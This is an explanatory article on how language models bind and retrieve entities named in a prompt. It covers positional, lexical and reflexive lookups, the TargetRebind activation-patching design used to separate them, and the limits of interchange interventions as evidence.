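# How language models mix positional, lexical and reflexive lookups of bound entities

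## What does it mean for a language model to bind and retrieve entities?

Entity binding is how a language model links things that a text mentions together, so that it can later use one to find another. Given the prompt "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam. What does Joe love?", the model has to answer "jam" rather than "ale", although both words appear just before the question. Its weights, which were fixed in training, contain nothing that connects this particular Joe with jam. The model therefore has to take the link from the prompt and hold it in its activations, the numbers it computes afresh for each text.

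Psychologists study a version of this problem in how people see a colour as belonging to one object and not to the one beside it. Binding was also a central issue in the 1980s debates over neural networks as models of the mind. By 2025, the prevailing view was that language models retrieve bound entities by position. For example, the model works out that the question concerns the second clause in a list and fetches the answer from that clause. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) argue in *Mixing Mechanisms*, published at ICLR 2026, that this positional lookup is reliable only in simple cases. On their account, models supplement it with a lexical lookup, which uses the identity of the word in the question, and a reflexive lookup, which follows a pointer that comes from the answer token and leads back to it.

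### Groups, queries and targets

Entities that share a clause form an entity group, so the prompt above has two groups, (Ann, ale) and (Joe, jam). Gur-Arieh and colleagues write the groups as the rows of a matrix:

$$\mathbf{G} = \begin{bmatrix} \text{Ann} & \text{ale} \\ \text{Joe} & \text{jam} \end{bmatrix}$$

The matrix has $n$ rows, one for each group in the prompt, and $m$ columns, one for each entity in a group. Here both are 2, but a clause like "Bob fills a bottle with beer" has $m = 3$. No entity occurs twice in the matrix, so every question has one right answer.

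The query entity is the one the question names, and the target entity is the one that answers it. In "What does Joe love?" the query entity is Joe and the target entity is jam. Jam comes second in its group, so the target place is 2. "Who loves jam?" reverses the roles in the same group, so the target place is 1. Human readers find the two questions about equally easy, but they are different problems for a transformer, the architecture behind all the models discussed here, because of how it moves information.

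### How information moves in a transformer

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token. It then processes these vectors through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to each vector. The running total for a token is its residual stream. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, give the standard formula for the token at place $t$ and layer $\ell$:

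$$\mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell+1)} = \mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}$$

The MLP term is a small network that works on each token separately. Only the attention term carries information between tokens. Because layers add to the stream, a much later layer can still read what an early layer wrote at a token.

Attention runs in parallel units called heads. Each head turns the vector of the token that is looking into a "query" $\mathbf{q}_t = W_Q\mathbf{r}_t$, and the vector of every token it might look at into a "key" $\mathbf{k}_s = W_K\mathbf{r}_s$. (This query is a vector and has nothing to do with the query entity.) The weight that token $t$ gives to token $s$ grows with the match between the two:

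$$\alpha_{ts} = \frac{e^{\,\mathbf{q}_t \cdot \mathbf{k}_s/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{u} e^{\,\mathbf{q}_t \cdot \mathbf{k}_u/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vector and $u$ runs over every token that token $t$ can look at. The head then collects a third vector from each token, its "value", in proportion to these weights. So the information by which a head finds a token can differ from the information it brings back. A head could find the token "jam" by a mark that means "second group" and return the word itself.

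In these models, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. When the model processes "Joe loves jam", the vector at "jam" can take in information about Joe, but not the reverse. The last entity of a group is therefore the natural place to store facts about the whole group. If a question asks for an earlier entity, that entity's vector has no information about the later ones, so the model has to find it another way.

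The model predicts its next word from the residual stream of the prompt's final token, so the information that identifies the answer must reach that token at some layer, followed by the answer itself. Much of the evidence about retrieval comes from experiments that overwrite the residual stream there.

### Causal models and interchange interventions

In this field, a causal model is a small program with named variables. Each variable has a rule that computes it from others, but an experimenter can override the rule and set the variable directly. The positional lookup needs only one variable, $P$, between the prompt and the answer. $P$ is the number of the group that contains the query entity, and the program returns the target entity of group $P$. For "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam. What does Ann love?" the program sets $P = 1$ and returns "ale". If an experimenter sets $P$ to 2, it returns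 "jam" regardless of the question.

The usual test of whether a real network contains anything that behaves like $P$ is the interchange intervention, also known as patching. The experimenter runs the network on an original input and a counterfactual input, then repeats the original run with one activation replaced by the corresponding activation from the counterfactual run.

The smallest useful example comes from Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger's talk *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*. The original is the Ann prompt just given. The counterfactual is "Joe loves tea, Ann loves pie. What does Ann love?", which moves Ann to the second group and changes the foods and drinks. An experimenter could copy the final token's vector from the counterfactual run into the original run at some middle layer. If the model then answers "jam", the vector carried something like "second group", because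 jam is not the right answer to either prompt. If it answers "pie", the vector already held the counterfactual answer. "Ale" is ambiguous because the vector may have carried nothing relevant, or it may have carried the name Ann, which still leads to ale in the original list. This pair of prompts can therefore reveal a lookup by position, but no answer would distinctly indicate a lookup by name.

One pair of inputs is weak evidence, so experimenters test many. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the patched network gives the same answer as the causal model after the matching change to its variable.

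### How the positional view arose, 2023 to 2025

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) took the first step towards the positional view in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, though they did not mention order as such. They proposed that a model marks both members of a pair with the same abstract label, a binding ID. To answer a question, the model looks for the attribute whose label matches that of the named entity. They worked mainly with LLaMA-30b, and their main task was to read that two people lived in the capitals of two countries and then answer where one of them lived. They patched the activations at the names and countries in the context, and froze the rest of it so that the change could not spread to later tokens.

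Their hypothesis was that the label is a vector that the model simply adds to the vector for the word. For an attribute $a$ in pair $k$:

$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

If so, we can easily estimate the difference between two labels by averaging the vectors of many attributes in the second pair and subtracting the average for the first pair. Feng and Steinhardt did this with 500 samples and used the difference to swap the labels of the two countries. Accuracy, scored against the original text, fell from 0.99 to 0.00 when they asked about the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second. Swapping the labels of the people had the same effect. Swapping both, which puts each person back with the right country, restored accuracy to 0.97 and 0.99. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

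For two pairs, this is very strong evidence that some label does the binding, but it doesn't show what the label encodes. Feng and Steinhardt also moved the two people's activations past each other in the text by editing the position information that attention uses, and the answers hardly changed. They called this position independence, but the test changed only the tokens' positions in the text. A label that meant "second in the list" would also pass, because the model would have written it into the activations before the move.

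Blends of binding vectors also worked as labels, provided that the labels of different pairs were far enough apart. When two labels were close, accuracy dropped towards 50%, which is chance for two pairs. Two or three labels can presumably be kept far enough apart easily, but the experiments don't show whether twenty could.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used longer lists and looked for the attention heads that perform the task. Their prompts had seven groups of the form "The apple is in Box F", followed by "Box F contains the". In Llama-7B they found a circuit of 72 heads that scored 0.66 on the task when every other head was replaced by its average output. The whole model also scored 0.66, so the circuit's faithfulness is 1.00. This means that these heads are enough to reproduce the model's accuracy, but it doesn't show what information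 they carry.

To find out what each head carries, Prakash and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from prompts where the correct object, the box label or the object's position differed. Forty heads near the end of the chain carried the object itself. Most heads in the two groups that feed them (5 of 7 and 14 of 20) carried the correct object's position. The conclusion that the model mainly tracks position rests on this result.

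In a follow-up, Prakash and colleagues tested how well position alone predicts the answer by patching the 5 transmitting heads from altered prompts. When random text preceded the list, which leaves every group in the same ordinal place, the model named the object at the matching place in 0.35 of cases, compared with 0.14 for guessing. None of the eleven variants exceeded 0.38. Part of the shortfall may come from patching so few heads while others still carried the original position, but the result is still weak for what is supposed to be the main signal. Adding a group at the start disturbed the signal more than adding random text did, so Prakash and colleagues guessed that the model numbers the groups from the beginning of the text.

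Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that number, or something close to it, in Llama2-7B. Over 1,000 prompts, also with seven groups, they collected the layer 8 vector at the box label in the question ("Z" in "Box Z contains the"). They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Along one direction, the boxes lined up in the order in which the prompts had listed them. They called this quantity an ordering ID (order ID). Adding filler words before the list changed the token positions but barely changed the order ID, so it tracks a box's place in the list rather than its token position. It also remained when they reworded the text so that the objects were no longer in the boxes, so the direction seems to encode order whether or not there is anything to bind.

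Dai and colleagues tested whether the model uses the direction by moving the first box's vector along it in equal steps. In one prompt the boxes held coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. One step changed the answer from coffee to stone, and two steps changed it to map. Three steps should have given coat but gave map again, while four, five and six steps gave string, watch and meat as expected. They explain that each place in the order occupies a range along the direction, so a step can land in the same range twice or skip one. Over many prompts, the fourth object was the most common answer after three steps, but the model also gave other objects. Order clearly has a causal effect, though an imprecise one. The same pattern appeared in five other datasets, in which people sold, moved or pushed the objects. But the edits changed only the vector in the question, and every question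 named the box or the person and asked for the object, never the reverse.

The lookback study (Prakash et al., 2025) is the most complete version of the positional view. In a lookback, the model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token alongside the payload, which is the content to be retrieved. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. When the model needs the content, an attention head forms a query from the pointer and a key from the address. The query matches the key, and the head copies the payload to the later token.

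Prakash and colleagues tested this on short stories about what characters believe. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say which drink is in one of the containers. The story has two groups of three entities (character, object, drink). The researchers propose that the model finds the drink through two lookbacks in a row. The first uses the order IDs of the character and the object to find the order ID of the right drink, and the second uses that order ID to find the drink's name.

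The evidence for the second lookback comes from the kind of patch described above. In the original story the correct answer was coffee, the second drink. In the counterfactual the characters and objects had changed places and the drinks were new, so the correct answer was tea, the first drink. The experimenters copied the final token's vector from the counterfactual to the original, one layer at a time, in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly without any patch. Patches between layers 34 and 52 consistently changed the answer to beer, which was the first drink in the original story but the correct answer to neither. After layer 56 the patch produced tea in all 80 cases, so by then the vector held the answer itself. The final token therefore receives the order ID first, and the model replaces it with a word somewhere between layers 52 and 56.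 A lookup by name would have kept the answer at coffee, so position determines the answer in this setting.

The setting is narrow, however. A list of two groups has no middle, so the order ID only has to separate two values. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the strong results for binding IDs and lookbacks all come from lists of two or three groups and from questions about the last entity in a group. In earlier work with seven groups, position affected the model's behaviour but predicted it with low faithfulness.

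But the two sets of studies differ in more than list length. In "The coffee is in Box Z" the object comes before the box, so the seven-group questions asked for the first entity in the group. The models were also much smaller than the one in the lookback study. From the earlier studies alone, we can't tell whether lookup by position fails because lists get long, because the target comes early in its group, or because small models are noisy. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report in their talk that accuracy stays above 98% as they add groups, even as the model's reliance on position drops, so longer lists can't simply be too hard.

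## What are the three lookups, and why would a model need more than one?

All three lookups start from the entity named in the question and end at the entity that answers it, but they differ in what the model holds in between. Gur-Arieh and colleagues define each lookup as a causal model with a single variable.

Let $G_{i,j}$ be the entity at place $j$ in group $i$. Suppose the question names the query entity $q$, which belongs to group $g$, and asks for the entity at target place $k$. The right answer is then the target entity $t = G_{g,k}$, and the three programs are:

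$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{positional:}\quad & P := g, && \text{return } G_{P,k} \\
\text{lexical:}\quad & L := q, && \text{return } G_{i,k} \text{ for the group } i \text{ that contains } L \\
\text{reflexive:}\quad & R := t, && \text{return } R \text{ if } R \text{ occurs in the prompt}
\end{aligned}
$$

In the prompt "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?", the query entity is Tim, who is in group 4, and the target place is 2. The positional program sets $P = 4$ and returns the second entity of the fourth group, which is tea. The lexical program sets $L = \text{Tim}$, finds the group that contains Tim and returns its second entity, also tea. The reflexive program sets $R = \text{tea}$, checks that tea occurs in the prompt and returns it.

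| Lookup | What its variable stores | Value here | How it finds the answer | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | The group's number in the list | 4 | Goes to group 4 and takes the entity at the target place | The model can't tell the group's number from its neighbours' |
| Lexical | The query entity | Tim | Finds the group with Tim in it and takes the entity at the target place | The stored name is not in the list |
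| Reflexive | The target entity | tea | Goes straight to tea | The stored target is not in the list |

The last two failures can't happen in an ordinary run, because the question and its answer both come from the list. They become possible when an experimenter patches in a value from a different prompt. Patching is also the only way to tell the lookups apart here, since all three return tea and a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used.

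Most people would probably write the lexical program, which Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, call the most intuitive of the three and, in scare quotes, "correct". The reflexive program's variable already contains the answer. Lee and colleagues say the model seems to have solved the question at an earlier step.

The condition at the end keeps the reflexive program from being trivial. $R$ stands for a pointer, information that lets an attention head find the token "tea" in the prompt. A model that held the word itself could output it whether or not the prompt contained it, but a pointer works only if the token is there. The order of the words explains why a model would find a pointer to the answer and then follow it, when it could look the answer up by name.

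### Why word order matters

In "What does Tim love?", the target comes after the query entity in its clause. The lexical lookup can then work in three steps:

1. As the model processes "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" takes in Tim's identity through attention. It now holds the word "tea" together with a label that means "Tim".
2. When the model reaches the question, the name Tim passes from the question's "Tim" to the final token.
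3. An attention head at the final token uses the name to form its query. The query matches the label at "tea", and the head brings back the word.

This is a lookback, as Prakash and colleagues use the term, with a name in place of an order ID. The label at "tea" is the address, the name at the final token is the pointer, and the word "tea" is the payload. The two copies of the name only need a high dot product after the head multiplies the pointer by its query matrix and the address by its key matrix, so they don't have to be identical.

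The procedure resembles an induction head, a type of attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever came next. But the word right after the earlier "Tim" is "loves", and the model makes its prediction at the end of the question rather than at "Tim". Prakash and colleagues make the related point that an induction head relies on information passed from one token to the next, while a lookback also sends a copy to the later token where it will be used.

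The first step happens before the model reads the question. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is why lookbacks develop in training. A model that reads from left to right can't anticipate every question someone might ask about a text, but it can store labels with the information that a later question might need.

The same procedure fails for the reversed question, "Who loves tea?" It would need a label meaning "tea" at the token "Tim", but "Tim" comes before "tea" and attention only carries information forwards. The "tea" in the question can read from "Tim" but can't write to it, so a head that looks for the person labelled "tea" has nothing to match.

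Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose the reflexive lookup as the way round this:

1. As the model processes the clause, the vector at "tea" takes in a pointer to "Tim".
2. The "tea" in the question attends to the "tea" in the list, which is the same word, and retrieves the pointer.
3. The pointer passes to the final token, where an attention head follows it to "Tim" and brings back the name.

This lookup is called reflexive because its pointer originates at "Tim" and leads back to "Tim". It needs one more retrieval than the lexical lookup, because the "tea" in the question has no pointer to Tim until it has attended to the list. The question "What does Tim love?" already contains the name that the lexical lookup needs.

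This argument shows that a lexical lookup can't answer "Who loves tea?", and that any link between "Tim" and "tea" has to be stored at "tea" or later. It doesn't show that the link is a pointer. On the lexical account, "tea" already carries Tim's identity as a label, so the model could in principle copy the name from there without going back to "Tim". Gur-Arieh and colleagues test separately whether "tea" carries a pointer or the finished answer.

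The restriction also applies in the other direction. For "What does Tim love?", the reflexive lookup would need "Tim" to hold a pointer to "tea", which comes later. The model could find "tea" by some other means and read the pointer there, but by then it would already have the answer. The reflexive lookup returns tea in the worked example because the definition sets $R$ to the right answer, but a transformer has no obvious way to give $R$ that value when the target comes last.

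Position avoids this problem. Tim is the fourth person in the list, and tea is the fourth thing that someone loves. The model can work out each number from earlier tokens alone and store it as an order ID. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model can read the number 4 from the earlier "tea" and then fetch the person with the same number. "What does Tim love?" works the same way with the roles reversed.

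### Why position isn't enough

If position works in both directions, it may be all a model needs for two or three groups. Longer lists are harder because the model has to tell each position number from the ones beside it.

The attention formula shows why this matters. Suppose a head is looking for the target in group $g$. The weight on that token, relative to the weight on the corresponding token in the next group, is

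$$\frac{\alpha_g}{\alpha_{g+1}} = e^{(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_g - \mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_{g+1})/\sqrt{d}}$$

For example, if the right token's attention score is 3 higher than its neighbour's, it gets about 20 times the weight, but if the score is only 0.5 higher, it gets about 1.6 times the weight. If the keys for "ninth" and "tenth" are nearly the same vector, the head will therefore collect a blend of the two answers. Lookup by name is less prone to this blending because the tenth name in a list has no particular reason to resemble the ninth.

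Lee and colleagues provide some evidence that the model has little room for numbers. They studied nine attention heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that often find the right box in a list of nine objects and boxes. They estimated how many independent directions each head uses to match tokens by order and by name. Order usually took 2 or 3 directions and names took 9 or 10. Both figures levelled off as the researchers added entities, so the model doesn't seem to make more room for numbers when the list is longer. This makes it plausible that the numbers run together, but doesn't prove it, since even a single direction can hold many values if they are far enough apart.

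*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) finds such crowding more directly. It supports the positional view, finding that models address stated facts by the order in which the text mentions them and that these addresses also steer answers in new contexts. But the addresses lie in a space with few dimensions, where later facts crowd together. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead find that the middle groups overlap while the first and last stay distinct. The two studies seem to disagree about the end of the list, though both find that order gets harder to read somewhere after the start.

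So a model has good reason to back up its positional lookup. Neither the lexical nor the reflexive lookup can handle both directions, so a model that has to answer both kinds of question needs both lookups. These backups would also explain why longer lists barely hurt accuracy.

It's less clear why the model would keep the positional lookup. The lexical and reflexive lookups together can answer every question in these tasks correctly, because no entity occurs twice and the query always comes either before or after the target. One possibility is that models track order whether or not they need it for binding, as the rewording test by Dai and colleagues suggests. Training would then have little reason to remove a signal that is usually right. Another is that real text repeats names, and a lookup by name can't choose between two Anns. Both explanations are guesses, and the argument from word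 order supports neither.

### Groups of three

Nine of the ten tasks that Gur-Arieh and colleagues use have three entities per group, and the tenth has two. In the three-entity tasks, the question includes the two entities other than the target. In their music task, for example, a clause might read "Mary performed pop music on the guitar", which gives the group (Mary, pop, guitar). Either entity in the question would be enough to identify the group, since no entity repeats, but including both matters because they can be on different sides of the target.

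If the question asks for the guitar, the target is the last entity. Its vector can contain information about both "Mary" and "pop", so the lexical lookup has two labels to match, but the reflexive lookup has no later entity to hold its pointer. If the question asks who performed pop music on the guitar, the target is "Mary", the first entity. Its vector can't contain information about the other two, so the lexical lookup has no label to match, but both of the later entities can hold a pointer to "Mary". If the question is "What music did Mary play on the guitar?", the target is "pop", the middle entity. "Pop" can carry "Mary" as a label, and "guitar" can carry a pointer to "pop", so either lookup can work.

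We should therefore expect a model to supplement the positional lookup with the reflexive lookup when the target comes first in its group, the lexical lookup when it comes last, and both when it comes in the middle. The patching results broadly follow this pattern, although the weights also depend on where the group is in the list.

The account also predicts that the lookup a model favours depends on whether the target comes before or after the entity named in the question, and that the target's place in the group matters only because it affects this order. These tasks can't test that prediction, because the three-entity questions always name both of the other entities, so a middle target always has one on each side. Questions that name only one of them could test it. For example, "What music did Mary play?" should favour the lexical lookup and "What music did someone play on the guitar?"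 should favour the reflexive one, even though the target is the middle entity, "pop", in both.

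## How can patching make the three signals give different answers?

To separate the three lookups with an interchange intervention, the experimenter must choose two prompts for which each lookup leads to a different entity after the patch.

### Why the list needs at least four groups

Two groups are too few to tell the three signals apart. In the Ann and Joe example, the only possible answers are ale and jam, so any signal that changes the answer, whether a position, a name or a pointer, must change it to the same item.

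A Stanford lecture from April 2026, CS 221M's *designing counterfactuals for causal abstraction*, gives three criteria for a good pair of prompts. Let $b$ be the original and $s$ the counterfactual, and let $\mathcal{A}_{X \leftarrow s}(b)$ be the causal model's output on $b$ after its variable $X$ takes the value it has on $s$. For any other variable $W$, the pair should satisfy:

$$
X(b) \neq X(s), \qquad \mathcal{A}_{X \leftarrow s}(b) \neq \mathcal{A}(b), \qquad \mathcal{A}_{X \leftarrow s}(b) \neq \mathcal{A}_{W \leftarrow s}(b)
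$$

The variable must differ between the prompts, changing it must change the output, and changing something else must not produce that same new output.

The lecture's binding example has three groups, and it shows why three aren't quite enough. The original is "Ann loves ale. Joe loves jam. Pete loves pie. We know that Ann loves". In the counterfactual, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie and Pete loves jam, in that order, and the prompt again asks about Ann. By the definitions of the three lookups, the patched position leads to jam, the pointer to pie and the name to ale. These answers differ, but the model also outputs "ale" without a patch. Because both prompts ask about Ann, the lexical variable never changes, and the pair fails the first two criteria for it.

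Distinguishing the three signals from each other and from "no effect" therefore takes four different answers, and so four groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report results for every list length from 3 to 20, but they don't explain how they count the ambiguous answers in lists of three. Under their general rules, the three signals always point to different groups, and the questions in the two prompts are always about different positions in the list. With only three groups, one signal must point to the group that the original question is about. It can't be the positional signal, so it must be the lexical or the reflexive one. If both rules hold for lists of three, the positional counts are still unambiguous, but some lexical or reflexive answers look the same as no effect. This is an inference from the stated rules, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't discuss.

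### The TargetRebind design

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their main design TargetRebind. The original is the four-group list used earlier, with the question "What does Tim love?" and the answer tea. The counterfactual uses the same eight words but pairs some of them differently:

$$
\mathbf{G} = \begin{bmatrix} \text{Ann} & \text{ale} \\ \text{Joe} & \text{jam} \\ \text{Pete} & \text{pie} \\ \text{Tim} & \text{tea} \end{bmatrix}
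\qquad
\mathbf{G}' = \begin{bmatrix} \text{Joe} & \text{ale} \\ \text{Ann} & \text{pie} \\ \text{Pete} & \text{jam} \\ \text{Tim} & \text{tea} \end{bmatrix}
$$

The counterfactual question is "What does Ann love?", and its correct answer is pie. At one chosen layer, the experimenter patches the final token's residual stream from the counterfactual run into the original run and leaves the vectors at every earlier token unchanged. The remaining layers then compute an answer from a final-token vector taken from the question about Ann and the original list, in which Ann loves ale.

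Each causal model now makes its own prediction:

1. Ann is in the second group of the counterfactual, so the patch sets $P = 2$. The second group of the original contains jam, and the positional lookup returns "jam".
2. The counterfactual question names Ann, so the patch sets $L = \text{Ann}$. Ann is in the first group of the original, and the lexical lookup returns "ale".
3. The counterfactual answer is pie, so the patch sets $R = \text{pie}$. Pie also occurs in the original, where Pete loves it, so the pointer has something to lead to and the reflexive lookup returns "pie".

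If the patch has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

Every difference between the prompts is necessary. If Ann and Joe kept their original places, Ann would be in the first group of both lists, and the positional and lexical signals would both lead to ale. If jam and pie kept their original places, the counterfactual answer would be jam, and the reflexive signal would lead to the same item as the positional signal. If the question were still about Tim, the lexical signal would lead back to tea.

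The same construction can aim the signals at any three groups in a list of any length. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups in the original that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals pick out, here 2, 1 and 3. The experimenter takes the query entity from group $i_L$ of the original and the target entity from group $i_R$, puts them together as group $i_P$ of the counterfactual, and fills the other groups with the leftover entities. Gur-Arieh and colleagues vary all three indices over the whole list, so they can measure how each signal's strength depends on where it points. In tasks with three entities per group, the two that the question names presumably have to come from the same group of the original, because otherwise the lexical signal would point to two groups.

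The paper also gives a version with boxes. In the original, the bottle is in box C, the pen in box A, the ball in box Q and the rock in box N, and the question is which box holds the rock. In the counterfactual, the bottle is in box Q, the ball in box A, the pen in box C and the rock in box N, and the question is which box holds the pen. The pen comes third in the counterfactual, and the third box in the original is Q.

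| Signal | Patched value, food and drink | Answer | Patched value, boxes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | Second group | jam | Third group | Q |
| Lexical | Ann | ale | pen | A |
| Reflexive | Pointer to pie | pie | Pointer to C | C |
| No effect | None | tea | None | N |

### Choosing the layer

Patching distinguishes the lookups only at the right layer. If the layer is too early, the final token hasn't yet received the information that identifies the answer. The final token already holds the word "pie" by the later layers, so patching there makes the model output "pie" regardless of which lookup found it.

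Gur-Arieh and colleagues choose the layer for their main experiments by patching the final token at one layer after another. They use the last layer where the patch doesn't yet carry over the finished answer. In gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model with about 2 billion parameters, the final token accumulates binding information in layers 16 to 18, and the chosen layer is 18. This layer differs between the nine models they test, but within each model it is the same for every task. Patching there produces the counterfactual answer no more often than chance, while patching one or two layers later produces it in most cases.

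"Pie" is both the reflexive prediction and the right answer to the counterfactual question, so if a model often answers "pie", the patch could have carried either a pointer to pie or the word itself. The comparison with the two later layers mostly avoids this ambiguity by using box questions in which the target comes last in its group. The reflexive lookup should contribute little there, so a sudden rise in counterfactual answers most likely means that the model has retrieved the word. When the target comes first, a strong reflexive signal would produce the same answers before retrieval, so the test couldn't locate the boundary. The choice of layer for those questions depends on the boundary being in the same place, which a separate experiment checks using counterfactual answers that don't occur in the original.

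Patching a single layer also captures the signals at only one point in the computation. The three signals may reach the final token at different layers, and the model may use them at different times. If one of them arrived mostly after layer 18, a patch there would underestimate its effect.

### Counting the answers

After each patch, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare the model's next-token distribution with the answers that the three lookups predict, and plot how often each prediction is correct. They classify any answer that none of the lookups predicts as mixed, except the original answer, which their worked example labels "no effect".

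With four groups, every item in the list is either one of the three predictions or the original answer, so the model cannot narrowly miss a prediction by naming some other item. Most of the experiments use 20 groups, which leaves 16 other items. A model that picked items at random would match any one signal's prediction 5% of the time and name one of those 16 items 80% of the time. A 20% share for one signal is therefore small, but four times what guessing would give.

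The "mixed" category contains answers that none of the three signals predicted exactly, so these answers don't necessarily come from a blend of signals. Gur-Arieh and colleagues find that they cluster around the group that the positional signal points to. Many are probably positional lookups that missed that group by a place or two. The positional category only includes exact hits, so it probably understates how much position influences the answer.

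The two prompts never ask about the same place, and this rule also affects the averages slightly. The positional signal is strongest when it points to the first or last group. If the original question is about the first group, the patch can't point there, so those trials miss one of the cases in which position works best. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues sort the trials by the group in the original question, the positional share dips at both ends. They attribute the dip to this gap in the sampling, so it isn't evidence that the model relies less on position for questions about those groups.

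### What the shares of answers can and can't show

If the patched model answers "ale" in the example, the patched vector must have carried something connected with Ann, because position would have led to jam, the pointer to pie, and a patch with no effect to tea. The design's main strength is that it can show when no program with only one of the three variables describes the model, as when the model follows position on some trials, the name on others and the pointer on the rest.

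But CS 221M warns, under its third criterion, that a pair of prompts rules out alternatives only within the causal model under test. A different process that starts from Ann's name and ends at her drink would also count as lexical. For example, the model could reach the same answer by finding the earlier "Ann" and then looking for whatever she loves, rather than by matching her name against a label stored at "ale".

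The design also separates the three signals' predictions but not the signals themselves, because the patch replaces the whole vector and so transfers position, name and pointer together. The three could occupy separate sets of directions in the residual stream or overlap, and the answers might look the same either way.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for testing this. It learns an invertible matrix $W$ that rearranges the vector so that a chosen variable has its own block of coordinates, and then it patches only that block. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the patched vector in a form equivalent to

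$$
\hat{\mathbf{h}} = W^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,W\mathbf{h}_{\text{orig}} + D\,W\mathbf{h}_{\text{cf}}\big]
$$

where $\mathbf{h}_{\text{orig}}$ and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{cf}}$ are the vectors from the original and counterfactual runs, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to replace and a 0 for each one to keep. TargetRebind is the special case $D = I$, which replaces everything. If the lexical signal had its own block, patching that block alone would bring in Ann's name while the position and pointer still came from the question about Tim. TargetRebind can't test that.

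A more serious problem for interpreting the shares is that the signals in the entity-binding tasks conflict only when someone patches the model. Other tasks have natural conflicts. For example, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) study how models choose pronouns and compare three possible mechanisms: correct binding of a person to a pronoun, a preference for the most recent pronoun, and a stereotype about the person's occupation. These mechanisms can conflict in ordinary text, so the model's choice shows which one prevails on realistic input.

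A signal's share of the patched answers therefore doesn't measure how much it contributes in an ordinary run. An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a list has four items, the positional signal adds 2 to the score of the item it points to, the lexical signal adds 3 to the score of the item it points to, and nothing else contributes. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

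| Situation | Probability of the positional signal's item | Probability of the lexical signal's item |
|---|---|---|
| The signals point to different items | 25% | 68% |
| Both point to the right item | 98% | 98% |
| Only the positional signal is present | 71% | – |
| Only the lexical signal is present | – | 87% |

If we count only the most likely answer, it matches the lexical signal in every conflict, and position has a share of zero. Yet in an ordinary run, position alone would make the right answer the most likely one, and it raises the model's confidence even when the name is also available. The real signals also boost and suppress one another, so their weights in a conflict may not hold when they agree. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested prompts in which two signals agree, the model consistently gave the answer they shared.

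### Does the patch push the model outside its normal range?

Patching can also mislead if it puts the network in a state that no real prompt would produce. The layers after the patch might then respond in ways unrelated to how the model normally retrieves entities.

Grant and colleagues show that partial patches easily have this effect. Suppose all the natural vectors of some type lie within a circle of radius $r$, including $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ on its edge. A patch can combine the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other to produce $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, about 41% further out than any natural vector. They also measured departures from the natural distribution in three common methods, including a replication of the averaged binding vectors that Feng and Steinhardt used.

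TargetRebind avoids this problem because it copies a complete vector that the model produced on a normal prompt. But the final token's vector now comes from a question about Ann, while the earlier tokens still contain a question about Tim and a list with different pairs. No ordinary prompt gives the later layers that combination. Grant and colleagues didn't test whole-vector swaps, so this is an inference from how the patch works.

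They distinguish harmless departures, which later layers ignore, from "pernicious" ones, which activate pathways that the model doesn't use on natural inputs. A pernicious patch can even produce the answer that the hypothesis predicts. Whether a departure does harm also depends on the claim. An unusual pathway matters a great deal for Gur-Arieh and colleagues' claim that the model retrieves entities this way in ordinary use. It wouldn't matter much if they claimed only that the final token's vector can steer the answer.

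In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) looked for ways to detect the pernicious kind. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers could switch them off after a patch and see whether the answer changed. They made about 1.4 million interventions, including some whole-vector swaps like those in TargetRebind.

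The patched vector's distance from natural vectors at the same place was a poor guide to whether a patch worked for the right reason. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying the successful patches that worked through a planted pathway, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These patches, which gave the right answer for the wrong reason, tended to be closer to the natural vectors than the other successful patches were. So it is only mildly reassuring that TargetRebind copies a natural vector.

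The same limitation applies to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which reports that patched activations in Gemma 3 stayed within the natural range. Their cosine similarity to the unpatched activations, which measures how closely two vectors align in direction, was above 0.99. But natural activations at those positions mostly had similarities of 0.997 or more to each other, so a patched activation could be above 0.99 and still be unusual. The paper also studied a different task.

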